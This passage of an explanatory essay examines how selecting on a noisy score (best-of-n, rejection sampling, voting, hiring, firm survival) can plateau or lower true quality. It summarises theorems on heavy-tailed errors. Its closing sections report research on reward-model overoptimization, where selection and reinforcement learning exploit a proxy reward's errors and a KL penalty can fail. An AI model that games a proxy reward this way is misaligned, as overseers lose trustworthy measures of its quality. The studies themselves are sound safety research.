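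There is a best limit on attempts because the tasks still unsolved by later attempts are the harder ones, even though a model's tenth attempt at a task is no worse than its first. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 2% correct, and the tests pass every correct program and 2% of wrong ones. A program that passes is almost certainly correct on an easy task but only about 51% likely to be correct on a hard one. With a penalty of 4, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it is at least 80% likely to be correct. The first two attempts produce a passing program for 99% of the easy tasks. From the third attempt on, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and accepting whatever passes loses more than it gains, so the best limit is two attempts.

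These experiments used human-written tests and models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks this simple. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies wherever a test passes some wrong answers. Developers often have to let a model write the tests as well, and Stroebl and colleagues point out that these tests may also reject correct programs.

### Stopping at the first good answer

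A model that retries until the tests pass is doing *rejection sampling*, drawing candidates one at a time and keeping the first whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling and best-of-n approach the same limit on quality at different speeds.

If 20% of all answers are right, and a test passes 60% of the right ones and 6% of the wrong ones, its slope is 10, so its ceiling is 71%. A random answer passes with probability 0.168, so rejection sampling needs about six draws on average. It reaches the ceiling because every answer it returns has passed. Best-of-six reaches only 51%, because a third of the time none of its six answers passes and it has to return one that failed. At other times it finds a passing answer early and keeps drawing for no benefit.

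Rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n, for the same average number of draws, whenever the score has a *concave* ROC curve, one that never gets steeper as F increases. With such a curve, answers with higher scores have equal or better odds of being correct. Best-of-n can become less accurate on right-or-wrong questions as n grows only if the curve is not concave. Fewer people use rejection sampling to improve answers, perhaps because they cannot fix the number of draws in advance and it is hard to run in parallel.

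The ceiling may also apply to training. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model to earn a higher reward, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Dorner and colleagues show that if the reward is a verifier's yes-or-no judgment, the best possible model's output approaches that of rejection sampling as the penalty goes to zero. A model trained this way would be as accurate as the answers its verifier accepts.

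### The same start, different ceilings

A ceiling can be far below 100%, so a selector would like to find it before generating thousands of candidates. An obvious way is to try small values of n and extend the curve. The results below are for two pass/fail tests when 20% of answers are right. The looser test is the one above. The stricter test passes 55% of right answers and 1.1% of wrong ones, a slope of 50.

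| Answers n | Accuracy with the looser test | Accuracy with the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 46.8% | 48.8% |
| 10 | 61.6% | 69.3% |
| 20 | 69.9% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 71.4% | 92.6% |

At n = 3, telling the two tests apart reliably would take about 100,000 trials of each, yet their ceilings differ by 21 percentage points. The accuracy of best-of-two is p² + 2p(1 − p) × (area under the ROC curve), and the two areas are almost equal. The ceiling, however, depends only on the ROC curve's slope at the origin, which contributes very little to the area.

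Dorner and colleagues prove this formally. Suppose we know the accuracy of best-of-n for every n up to some N, and we change the ROC curve only where F is below some small δ. This changes only how right answers rank against the highest-scoring fraction δ of wrong answers. In the formula for accuracy, ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ is between 0 and 1, so changing it over a stretch of length δ alters the accuracy by at most (1 − p) × n × δ. A small enough δ keeps this change below any tolerance for every n up to N. But the ceiling depends entirely on that stretch. As n grows, accuracy approaches zero if every wrong answer in the stretch outscores every right answer, and 100% if some right answers outscore every wrong one.

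With p = 0.2, N = 100 and a tolerance of one percentage point, δ is 1 in 8,000. So the top-scoring 1 in 8,000 of wrong answers can determine whether selection ends in complete failure or perfect accuracy, yet they hardly affect anything a selector could observe with up to 100 answers per question.

Knowing that the curve is concave helps only a little. Accuracy then cannot fall, so the ceiling is at least as high as the accuracy already observed. But Dorner and colleagues prove that the same small-sample observations remain compatible, within any tolerance, with an eventual accuracy of 100%. Knowledge of the very top of the scale would help, either from a good reason to expect a particular shape or from checking many top-scoring answers by hand. The theorem leaves open how often real verifiers behave so differently at the top.

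Their experiments show that verifiers can diverge at modest values of n. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. Models from the Qwen3 and Llama families wrote the answers. The same models or others acted as verifiers, reasoning about each answer and marking it from 0 to 10. In most runs, the verifier marked each answer five times, and the researchers averaged the marks to get a finer scale.

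For a few individual questions, they collected 1,000 marked answers each, estimated the ROC curve, and compared the accuracy it predicted with the accuracy of simulated selection. The two matched closely. This confirms the formulas but is a weak test of forecasting, because the same 1,000 answers produced both the curve and the simulated results. On one GSM8K question, different verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. Answers also tied at the maximum mark, so rejection sampling often stopped after a few draws even with the threshold set there, and the threshold could not go higher.

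The researchers also ran both methods on the full test sets, using a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write the answers and limiting rejection sampling to 25 draws per question. Rejection sampling did better with the same amount of compute, but best-of-n caught up as the number of answers grew. On GSM8K, a verifier with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 32 billion did equally well when little compute was used, and a gap opened only when more was used. A user who compared them on a few answers per question could reasonably have chosen the smaller one.

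### When the candidates supply the score

Errors that all candidates share usually don't affect which one is chosen, but they can do harm when the score depends on how much the candidates agree. For example, a teacher who has lost the answer key might mark each answer by how many pupils gave it. This works well if the pupils make different mistakes, but badly if they all learned the same one.

*Majority voting* applies this idea to language models. The model answers a question n times, and the user takes the most common answer, without needing a verifier. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call the limit of this method the *modal ceiling*. As n grows, the vote becomes more certain to pick the model's most likely answer, so accuracy on a question approaches 100% if that answer is right and zero if it is wrong. Over a set of questions, accuracy converges to the share for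 which the model's most likely answer is right.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers the rest of the time. Voting among a hundred answers lowers the chance of being right from 30% to about 11%, and voting among a thousand lowers it to less than 1 in 10,000. Yet the right answer is almost certain to be among the hundred. If the model's mistakes had all been different, the right answer would easily have won the vote with 30%.

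Bay and Yearick measured where voting stops improving results, using a public record of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, answering each MATH500 problem 256 times. About 27% of single answers were right. Voting raised this to 45% by about 64 answers per problem, and further answers made little difference. For 88% of the problems, at least one of the 256 answers was right. Only 20% of the problems got right answers more than half the time, so more than half of the problems that voting got right were ones where most answers were wrong but the wrong answers were scattered. In another public record, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered GSM8K questions up to 10,000 times each. Every question got at least one right answer, but voting levelled off at 87%, compared with 77% for a single answer.

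So the harm in the paper's title occurs on individual questions. Overall accuracy in these records rose and then levelled off, and voting was well worth doing up to that point. Bay and Yearick expect accuracy to level off at a higher point under settings that make a model's answers more varied. They describe an experiment to test this but have not run it.

They also describe a *correlation ceiling*, which concerns a different use of repeated answers. Let ρ be the correlation between getting a question right on one attempt and getting it right on another. For estimating a model's average accuracy over a set of questions, n attempts at one question are worth only

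n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent attempts, which can never exceed 1/ρ. In the records that Bay and Yearick examined, ρ was between about 0.4 and 0.6, mostly because some questions are much harder than others. Ten thousand attempts at one question were therefore worth about two attempts at questions picked at random, and anyone who wants to know a model's average should add questions instead.

Voting among repeated attempts by one model stalls because the most common answer is wrong, not because of this ceiling. Once the question is fixed, the attempts are nearly independent, and Bay and Yearick put their remaining correlation at about 0.0007. Correlation does limit a vote among different judges who tend to make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine language models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula, the nine were equivalent to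 about 2.2 independent judges. A tenth judge with the same correlation would add only 0.03 to that figure, and no number of judges could raise it above 2.6.

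## When harder selection lowers quality

At a plateau, extra candidates only waste effort, but with other kinds of error the winner's expected quality falls as the pool grows. A few candidates whose scores are far less accurate than the rest can cause this, even if the test is unbiased for every candidate and its errors are unrelated to quality.

### One applicant in a hundred

Suppose job performance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For 99% of applicants, the test error also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For the other 1%, the error has a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because an exhausted examiner marked their papers. Large errors lower scores as often as they raise them. Good and bad applicants are equally likely to get the exhausted examiner, and the employer does not know who did. The figures below are approximate.

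| Applicants n | Winner's expected quality | Same, without the 1% | Chance that the winner is badly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 4% |
| 50 | 1.34 | 1.59 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.27 | 1.77 | 30% |
| 300 | 0.81 | 2.03 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 2.29 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 2.72 | nearly 100% |

In the row for a thousand applicants, ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best of the roughly 990 ordinary applicants scores about 4.6. About ten applicants are badly measured, and each has roughly a one in three chance of scoring above 4.6, so there is only about a 4% chance that none does. The highest of the ten scores about 15. Quality accounts for 1/101 of the variance in their scores, so a score of 15 implies an expected quality of about 0.15. Weighting 0.15 by 96% and the ordinary winner's expected quality of 2.29 by 4% gives an expected quality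 of about 0.24 for the selected applicant.

With fifty applicants, there is often no badly measured person in the pool, and the employer gets most of the benefit of an accurate test. Expected quality peaks there, at about 1.34, and pools of 30 to 100 do nearly as well. This test has a validity of 0.58. The bell-curve test has a lower validity, 0.5, but an employer who uses it to choose from a thousand applicants gets someone of expected quality 1.62.

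Expected quality starts to rise again at around 2,000 applicants. By then the top scorer is almost always someone who was badly measured, and among badly measured applicants, those with higher scores are still very slightly better on average. But this second rise is too slow to be useful in practice. Expected quality is 0.38 with a million applicants, and the employer would need more than 10⁴⁰ to match the expected quality she had with fifty.

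### Unequal precision

In this pool, expected quality is highest, at 1.9, for applicants who score about 4.25. It falls to about 0.3 for those who score 6, because 91% of the applicants with such an extreme score are badly measured.

If the employer knew which papers the exhausted examiner had marked, she could correct for it by halving the ordinary scores and dividing the others by 101. An applicant with an ordinary score of 2 would then rank above one whom the exhausted examiner had given 15, and the best of a thousand would again have an expected quality of about 2.29. Shrinkage changes the order of the candidates here because the scores are not equally reliable, and the new order raises the expected quality of the top candidate by two standard deviations.

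Rankings of schools by average exam results have this problem, because an average over few pupils is noisier than an average over many. Suppose pupils' results have a standard deviation of 1 and schools' true quality has one of 0.1. Chance then adds a variance of 0.05 to the average of a school with 20 pupils and 0.002 to that of a school with 500. If a tenth of the schools are small and the rest are large, about 98% of the schools that average above 0.4 are small. A small school that averages 0.5 has an expected quality of 0.08, while a large school that averages 0.2 has an expected quality of 0.17. Small schools also fill the bottom of the ranking for the same reason.

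The variance can also come from what the candidates do. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model by James March in which firms compete for the best performance in an industry, and each firm's result is drawn from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. With very many competitors, the winner is likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean. Suppose half the firms have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the best of n cautious firms averages 1 + m(n) and the best of n risky ones averages 1.5 × m(n). The risky average is higher once m(n) passes 2, at about 27 firms in each group. A higher mean adds the same amount at every n, but the benefit of a larger spread grows with n. A weak firm that only cares about coming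 first therefore has a reason to take risks.

Forecasters can gain a reputation this way. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge commercial hit, may be a sign of poor judgment. Someone who often makes wild predictions will correctly predict more extreme events than a careful forecaster who seldom predicts one.

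### Why extreme selection can return the average

In the mixture, harder selection eventually starts to raise quality again, but with a truly heavy-tailed error it may never do so. The difference depends on how much a good candidate's quality helps her pass a very high mark. The table shows how many times as likely a candidate of quality 1 is to pass as a candidate of quality 0. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1, or a power law in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³.

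| Pass mark | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.37 |
| 100 | over 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.03 |

The constant ratio in the middle column produces plateaus. In the last column the ratio shrinks towards 1, so at a high enough pass mark the good candidate has almost no advantage.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) turns this into a theorem. It assumes that quality and error are independent and that quality has a finite mean. The error must be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means, roughly, that when two such errors have an enormous sum, one of them supplies nearly all of it. The error's upper tail must also be so much heavier than quality's that, as the pass mark t rises, the chance of an error above t divided by the chance of a quality above t grows like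 some power of t greater than 1. Under these conditions, the expected quality of the candidates who pass approaches the average of the whole pool as t rises, so an employer who tests an enormous number of people against a very high pass mark does little better, on average, than one who picks at random.

The proof fixes a high pass mark t and groups the candidates by quality, using a boundary h that grows with t but far more slowly.

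Nearly all candidates have a quality between −h and h. To pass, they need an error of about t, where the tail of the error distribution is nearly flat. A candidate of quality h, who needs an error of at least t − h, is therefore hardly more likely to pass than one of quality −h, who needs at least t + h. So the candidates in this group who pass have almost the same mix of qualities as the whole group.

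Candidates with quality below −h are rare, and because they need a larger error to pass than the others do, they are no more common among those who pass than among all candidates. Candidates between h and t − h need both fairly high quality and a fairly large error. When errors are subexponential, this combination is so much less likely than a single huge error that these candidates make up a vanishing share of those who pass.

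That leaves candidates with quality above t − h, who can pass with little help from error. They are extremely rare, but each contributes a quality of about t to the average. Their contribution disappears only if quality's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t, which is the reason for that condition.

Thomas and Kwa also prove that expected quality grows without limit as selection gets harder, provided that the error has a light enough tail and that quality is independent of the error and has a finite mean and no upper limit. The tail is light enough if, for any fixed step, such as 1, the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of an error above t as t rises. Bell curves have this property, which makes the tail lighter than any exponential. The proof compares candidates whose quality is below some level c with those above c + 1. To pass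 the same threshold, a candidate in the worse group needs an error at least one unit larger. As the threshold rises, that extra unit becomes so unlikely that almost everyone who passes has quality of at least c, however high c is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already shown this for errors that are bounded or follow a bell curve.

Both theorems describe a limit, which selection may approach only at very large n. The errors in the mixture come from two bell curves, so they are light-tailed, and the reassuring theorem applies even to the employer who hired so badly from a thousand applicants. But its guarantee of unlimited quality requires pools larger than she will ever have. For a real selector, the frequency of large errors at the n she uses matters more than the eventual shape of the tail.

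### Power laws

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how quality falls under harder selection when errors follow a power law. Their third and fourth theorems assume that quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and that errors have a minimum of η, above which their density is proportional to x^(−β). A smaller β means a heavier tail. With β = 5 and η = 0.2, the validity is 0.95, which few real tests achieve, and expected quality behaves as follows.

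| Share of candidates kept | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| 33% | 0.82 |
| 9% | 0.91 |
| 0.4% | 0.81 |
| 1 in 2,100 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 21,000 | 0.63 |
| 1 in 250,000 | 0.57 |

Among candidates who pass a high mark, score and quality are negatively correlated. A power-law error that exceeds x does so by x/(β − 2) on average, so candidates who needed a larger error to pass also tend to exceed the mark by more. If β = 5 and the pass mark is 2, a candidate of quality 0 needs an error of at least 2. Errors that large average 2.67, so that is the candidate's expected score after passing. A candidate of quality 1 needs an error of at least 1, and errors that large average 1.33, so this better candidate's expected score after passing is only 2.33.

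By the third theorem, this negative correlation fades as selection tightens, in proportion to the share kept raised to the power 1/(β − 1). At β = 5, the selector has to keep one-sixteenth as large a share to halve the correlation. By then, the expected quality is moving back toward 0.5.

The fourth theorem deals with very accurate tests. Even with a validity of 0.99995, score and quality have a correlation of about −0.33 among the top 0.2% at β = 5, and for β near 4 the theoretical limit is −0.5. The top 0.2% in the example still have an average quality of 0.997. The negative correlation means that the selector should not go further up the scale, but it is not much of a guide to the quality of the people she has already kept.

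El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a selector who fears heavy tails should keep a share of at least √(1/r² − 1). For the test in the table, this minimum is 33%, which is too cautious. Quality rises as she reduces the share to 9%, then falls, returning to its level at 33% only when she keeps about 0.6%.

Their fifth theorem lets quality follow a power law too, with a density proportional to g^(−γ). If quality has a heavier tail than error (γ < β), the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates approaches 1. Harder selection then works better, because a very high score nearly always belongs to a candidate of very high quality. Exchanging quality and error in Thomas and Kwa's theorem similarly shows that the winner's expected error returns to its average if quality's tail is sufficiently heavier. A firm looking for the rare invention worth a thousand ordinary ones may be in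 this position if its judges' mistakes are not equally extreme.

If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation at the top turns negative again and then fades, but this can require very strict selection. In an example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, with β = 3.5, γ = 7 and errors spread 1/256 as widely as quality, the decline begins only when the selector keeps about one candidate in four million.

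They could not solve the case of evenly spread quality and log-normal errors, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. In their computations, expected quality rises, falls and then rises past its earlier peak, though they have doubts about the numerical accuracy. Even if the second rise is real, expected quality must eventually return to 0.5 by Thomas and Kwa's theorem, because log-normal errors are subexponential and quality is bounded here.

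### Top performers who are not the most able

A person's achievements are also a noisy measurement of ability. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) show that the highest performers may have lower expected ability than people who performed merely well, and conclude that one should not imitate or praise the highest performers. This depends on whether the extreme result requires luck or could come from skill alone.

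In one of their two models, performance is skill plus noise. In the other, agents go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next more likely, as when an early break in a career leads to further opportunities. The agents with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with a fairly high number. Highly skilled agents are rare and succeed most of the time anyway, so a lucky start adds little to their record. Moderately skilled agents are far more common, and the few who start with a run of luck end up with the most successes.

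Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, apply the idea to firms that survive repeated rounds of competition. They simulated an industry of 50 firms. On average, half had a skill of 1 and the rest a skill of 0. Each firm kept the luck it drew on entry. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When it followed a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. Someone looking for a firm to copy would have done better to pick one that had survived 20 periods than one that had survived 100.

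For this two-level case, they identify exactly which distributions return the share to its starting point. These are the *long-tailed* distributions, meaning that an error above a large c is almost certain to exceed c + 1. The share declines because of the order in which firms fail. Unskilled firms with ordinary luck fail early, so the unskilled firms that remain have had extremely good luck. Many skilled firms with ordinary luck have survived because of their skill, but they are only just above the bar. As the bar keeps rising, skilled firms fail more often than unskilled ones. If the bar is a fixed standard rather than a comparison with rivals, it stops rising and the decline does not occur.

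The effect also disappears if firms draw new luck in every period. Denrell and colleagues prove that the share of skilled firms then rises in every round, whatever the distribution of luck. With Cauchy luck, a skilled firm has a 50% chance of performing above 1 and an unskilled firm has a 25% chance, so each round that keeps only firms above 1 doubles the odds that a remaining firm is skilled. After five rounds with new luck each time, 1.6% of firms remain, and 97% of them are skilled. If a single cut keeps the same share of firms, only 51% of them are skilled.

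Denrell and colleagues suggest that academic careers may resemble the case where harder selection lowers quality, because citations accumulate, early recognition attracts resources, and a candidate for promotion has to beat others with the same advantages. They also name fields where the effect should not appear, such as sprinting, since nobody who normally runs 100 metres in 15 seconds will run it in under 10 by luck.

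The evidence from real careers is mixed. A blog post, *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, summarises a 2023 study of Swedish men who had taken a standard cognitive test for compulsory military service. Average scores rose with later earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year, then levelled off, with a slight dip among the very highest earners. This is closer to a plateau than a fall. The test also measured only cognitive ability, and top earners may well differ in motivation or social skill.

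For academic papers, the pattern may be different again. *Decision making and problem solving in organizations*, an editorial, reports a study in which Liu and Tsay compared citations with a survey of academics about merit. The two diverged most among papers with moderately high citation counts, rather than among the most cited. Their explanation is that prestige and close networks can raise a mediocre paper's citations to some extent, but the most cited papers needed both early recognition and high quality. If they are right, quality can raise a paper's citations further than luck can, and readers have reason to trust the most cited papers more than those just below them.

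### Worse than random

Heavy tails alone never make selection worse on average than picking at random, as long as error and quality are independent. With a pass mark of 10, candidates whose error is exactly 3 pass if their quality is at least 7, so those who pass are at least as good on average as all the candidates with that error. Because error and quality are independent, that group has the same average quality as the whole pool. The same holds for every other size of error, and therefore for all candidates together.

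The argument fails if bad candidates have different errors from good ones. Thomas and Kwa construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, yet harder selection still lowers quality without limit. In one version, quality follows a bell curve, and applicants of at least average quality get a score equal to their quality. Applicants of below-average quality V bluff, which raises their score by V² − V or lowers it by the same amount, with equal chances. Someone with a quality of −3 therefore scores either 9 or −15.

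Applicants who score above 1 are still good on average, with an expected quality of 0.5. Above 2 the expected quality is −0.3, above 4 it is −2.4, and above 9 it is −3.3. It keeps falling without limit as the cutoff rises, because an applicant who scores 9 honestly must have a quality nine standard deviations above the mean, while one who bluffs successfully need only have a quality three standard deviations below it.

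El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in their sixth theorem that harder selection can lower quality even when the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality. A selector who checked the test for bias and spread, separately for good and bad candidates, would find nothing wrong. But in their example, worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors, with β falling from 5 for the best towards 4 for the worst. As the pass mark rises, the candidates with the heaviest tails come to dominate the group that passes, and the expected quality of that group falls without limit.

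Dependence does not always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and work through two cases. In the first, quality and error jointly follow bell curves and have a covariance c. For a high pass mark t, the expected quality of those who pass is then about

t × (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

As long as quality varies more than the error does, this grows without limit for every possible c, although the correlation between score and quality among those who pass goes to zero. They call this combination *benign* Goodhart.

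Their condition on the variances is stricter than necessary. The formula grows with t whenever Var(V) + c is positive, that is, whenever the test has positive validity. The employer's test meets this weaker condition, with c = 0 and an error variance three times that of quality. If c were −1.5 instead, the fraction would be −0.5 and harder selection would find worse people, but the validity would also be −0.5, so she should hire the lowest scorers.

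In their second case, quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger for worse candidates. As the score cutoff t rises, the expected quality of those selected falls toward 0, the lowest possible value, roughly as (η/t)^(b − 1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter error tail. With η = 1 and b = 3, candidates who score above 20 have an expected quality of about 0.0025, compared with 1 for a random pick. A lighter tail makes quality fall faster because large errors are then more concentrated among the worst candidates. When errors depend on quality, the selector therefore can't predict the damage from the heaviness of the tail alone.

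### Outside the tested range

The most familiar way for error to depend on quality is extremal Goodhart, where selection moves beyond the range in which the proxy works. Suppose an applicant's expected quality is half her score (both in standard deviations) up to a score of 3, but people who score above 3 are no better than average, perhaps because they enjoy tests more than work. Scores follow a normal distribution, which has no heavy tail.

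The winner's expected quality reaches about 1.05 with a hundred applicants and drops to about 0.4 with a thousand. It is practically zero with ten thousand, because somebody almost certainly scores above 3. The employer would hardly notice the defect in a validation study, because the validity barely changes, as with the applicants who had seen the answers, and a study of a thousand people would include only one or two who score above 3. If she later picks the best of a million, the winner will score about 4.9, where the study has no data.

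Talent scouts face this difficulty. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* that decades of research on exceptional performance in science, music, sport and chess dealt mainly with young people and performers below the elite. That research emphasized early success and extensive practice in a single discipline. An academy that uses these signs to look for future world champions is extrapolating from people who mostly never reached that level.

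Critics' main objection to the theorems about independent errors is that independence is implausible wherever selection is strong enough to matter. The objection rests on cases where the error does not behave like random noise added to the truth. For example, a smiling face is good evidence of a happy person in ordinary life, but it is no evidence in a shop full of dolls. Similarly, an expert's good opinion of a research plan is some evidence that the plan is good, unless the plan comes from someone with an extraordinary gift for misleading experts.

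The two researchers who proved the theorems granted that independence between error and quality is a strong assumption, and said that extremal Goodhart is probably the more important problem overall. But they had set out to study regressional Goodhart, and others had already shown that pursuing one goal can damage another. They found it more interesting that selection can fail completely even when the error is unrelated to quality.

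That is a fair defence of the pessimistic theorem, since the failure it describes can happen without dependence, but it does not extend to the optimistic one. A selector who knows that her errors are light-tailed and unbiased still cannot conclude that harder selection is safe. Kwa later gave an example in which quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Applicants within one standard deviation of the average have a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2, and the test measures everyone else perfectly.

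If everybody had the larger error, expected quality would be a fifth of the score and would grow without limit. Here, expected quality is about 0.9 at a score of 2, only 0.3 at a score of 4, and about 0.6 at a score of 10. As scores increase further, it approaches 1 but never exceeds it, because mediocre applicants with a quality near 1 need the least luck and come to dominate the mediocre group. (Kwa thought that the limit was zero.) The employer has made her test more accurate for the best and worst applicants, but hard selection now works less well because excellent people can no longer be lucky, so the highest scores go to lucky mediocre people.

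## Rise and fall measured in language models

To find out which of these curves a real score produces, a researcher needs large pools of candidates and a way to check every candidate's quality afterwards. An employer cannot run this test because she would have to hire the people she wants to reject. The test is much easier with language models, since a model can write thousands of answers to one question at little cost, and the plan to score the answers does not change them. A researcher can also use one pool to estimate the result of best-of-n for every n up to the pool's size, by averaging over all the ways of drawing n answers from it.

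### A model in place of human judges

Measuring quality is the expensive part. If quality means what people prefer, researchers have to pay people to compare answers, and small differences take many comparisons to detect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a model in place of the human judges.

Their *gold* model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and its score counted as the true quality V. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices and used them as proxies. They then selected the best of n answers by a proxy's score U, with n as high as 60,000, and checked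 that answer's gold score. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score first rose and later fell.

### KL divergence

The researchers plotted the gold score against the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far selection shifts the distribution of answers. If an answer x has probability Q(x) before selection and P(x) after it, the divergence is the sum over all answers of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero if selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

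For best-of-n, nobody needs to know these probabilities. Let u be the share of all possible answers that score lower than a given one. A random answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. For the winner to be at u, one of the n draws must land there and the other n − 1 must land below it, so the winner is n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a random answer to be at u. The logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the winner, ln u averages −1/n, so

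KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This holds for any model, question and proxy, as long as no scores tie. For large n it is close to ln n − 1, so each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3.

### The fitted curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a simple formula fits the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence,

expected quality of the winner = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants for each proxy, and quality is measured from the average unselected answer.

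The first term, ad, nearly matches the normal model, in which the winner's expected quality is r × m(n) standard deviations. Because m(n) stays between 1.30 and 1.35 times d for n from 10 to 10,000, a proxy with normally distributed errors unrelated to quality would have a of about 1.3r and b near zero. The second term measures the departure from that case. The researchers expect most of this departure to be extremal Goodhart, because strong selection finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

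The curve's slope is a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where its height is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) Since ln n is about d² + 1, the peak comes at

n ≈ exp(1 + a²/(4b²)).

The table shows two invented proxies, both with a = 0.8.

| Answers n | KL divergence | d | Winner's quality, b = 0.20 | Winner's quality, b = 0.16 |
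|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Quality peaks at about 150 answers with the first proxy and about 1,400 with the second. Lowering b by a fifth makes the best n more than nine times as large but raises peak quality by only a quarter. The peaks are broad. With the first proxy, any n from 30 to 1,000 gets within 5% of the best achievable quality, so a rough estimate of the best n is enough.

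The researchers chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. The formula is a guess for n far beyond 60,000. For example, it implies that with about 24 million or more candidates, the first proxy in the table would pick worse answers than a random draw.

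### What moves the peak

Both a and b change smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's number of parameters. Larger proxies have a smaller b and reach higher gold scores.

More training data also raises the gold score and reduces the later fall, although a and b vary less regularly with data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. Weak evidence suggests that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under selection, whether their accuracy comes from size or from data.

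Answers from a model with 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller model's and gained less from selection, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both models.

These curves are averages over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" at n = 10, which had a gold score of 0.48. At n between 100 and 1,000 it picked an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it picked one about potholes, which scored 0.55.

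The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgment, so selection that exploits its mistakes counts as an improvement. For example, a person would surely prefer the sponge to the pothole, but the gold model did not rate it higher. The gold model and the proxies also share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may make some of the same mistakes. If they do, the experiment would understate the fall in quality that people would notice. Unlike human judges, the gold model also always ranks a given pair the same way.

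### Training with a KL penalty

Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a rise and fall with a different shape, d(a − b ln d). *Direct alignment* methods train on the preference comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

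Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the same divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Many changes to a model affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score but still increase the divergence.

Developers still often try to stop a model from exploiting the proxy's errors by keeping it close to the original. They subtract β × KL from the reward, where β is a constant and KL is the divergence from the original model. In Gao's experiments, this penalty worked like stopping the training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

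*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a penalty on divergence from the original model can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence while its answers are no better than before.

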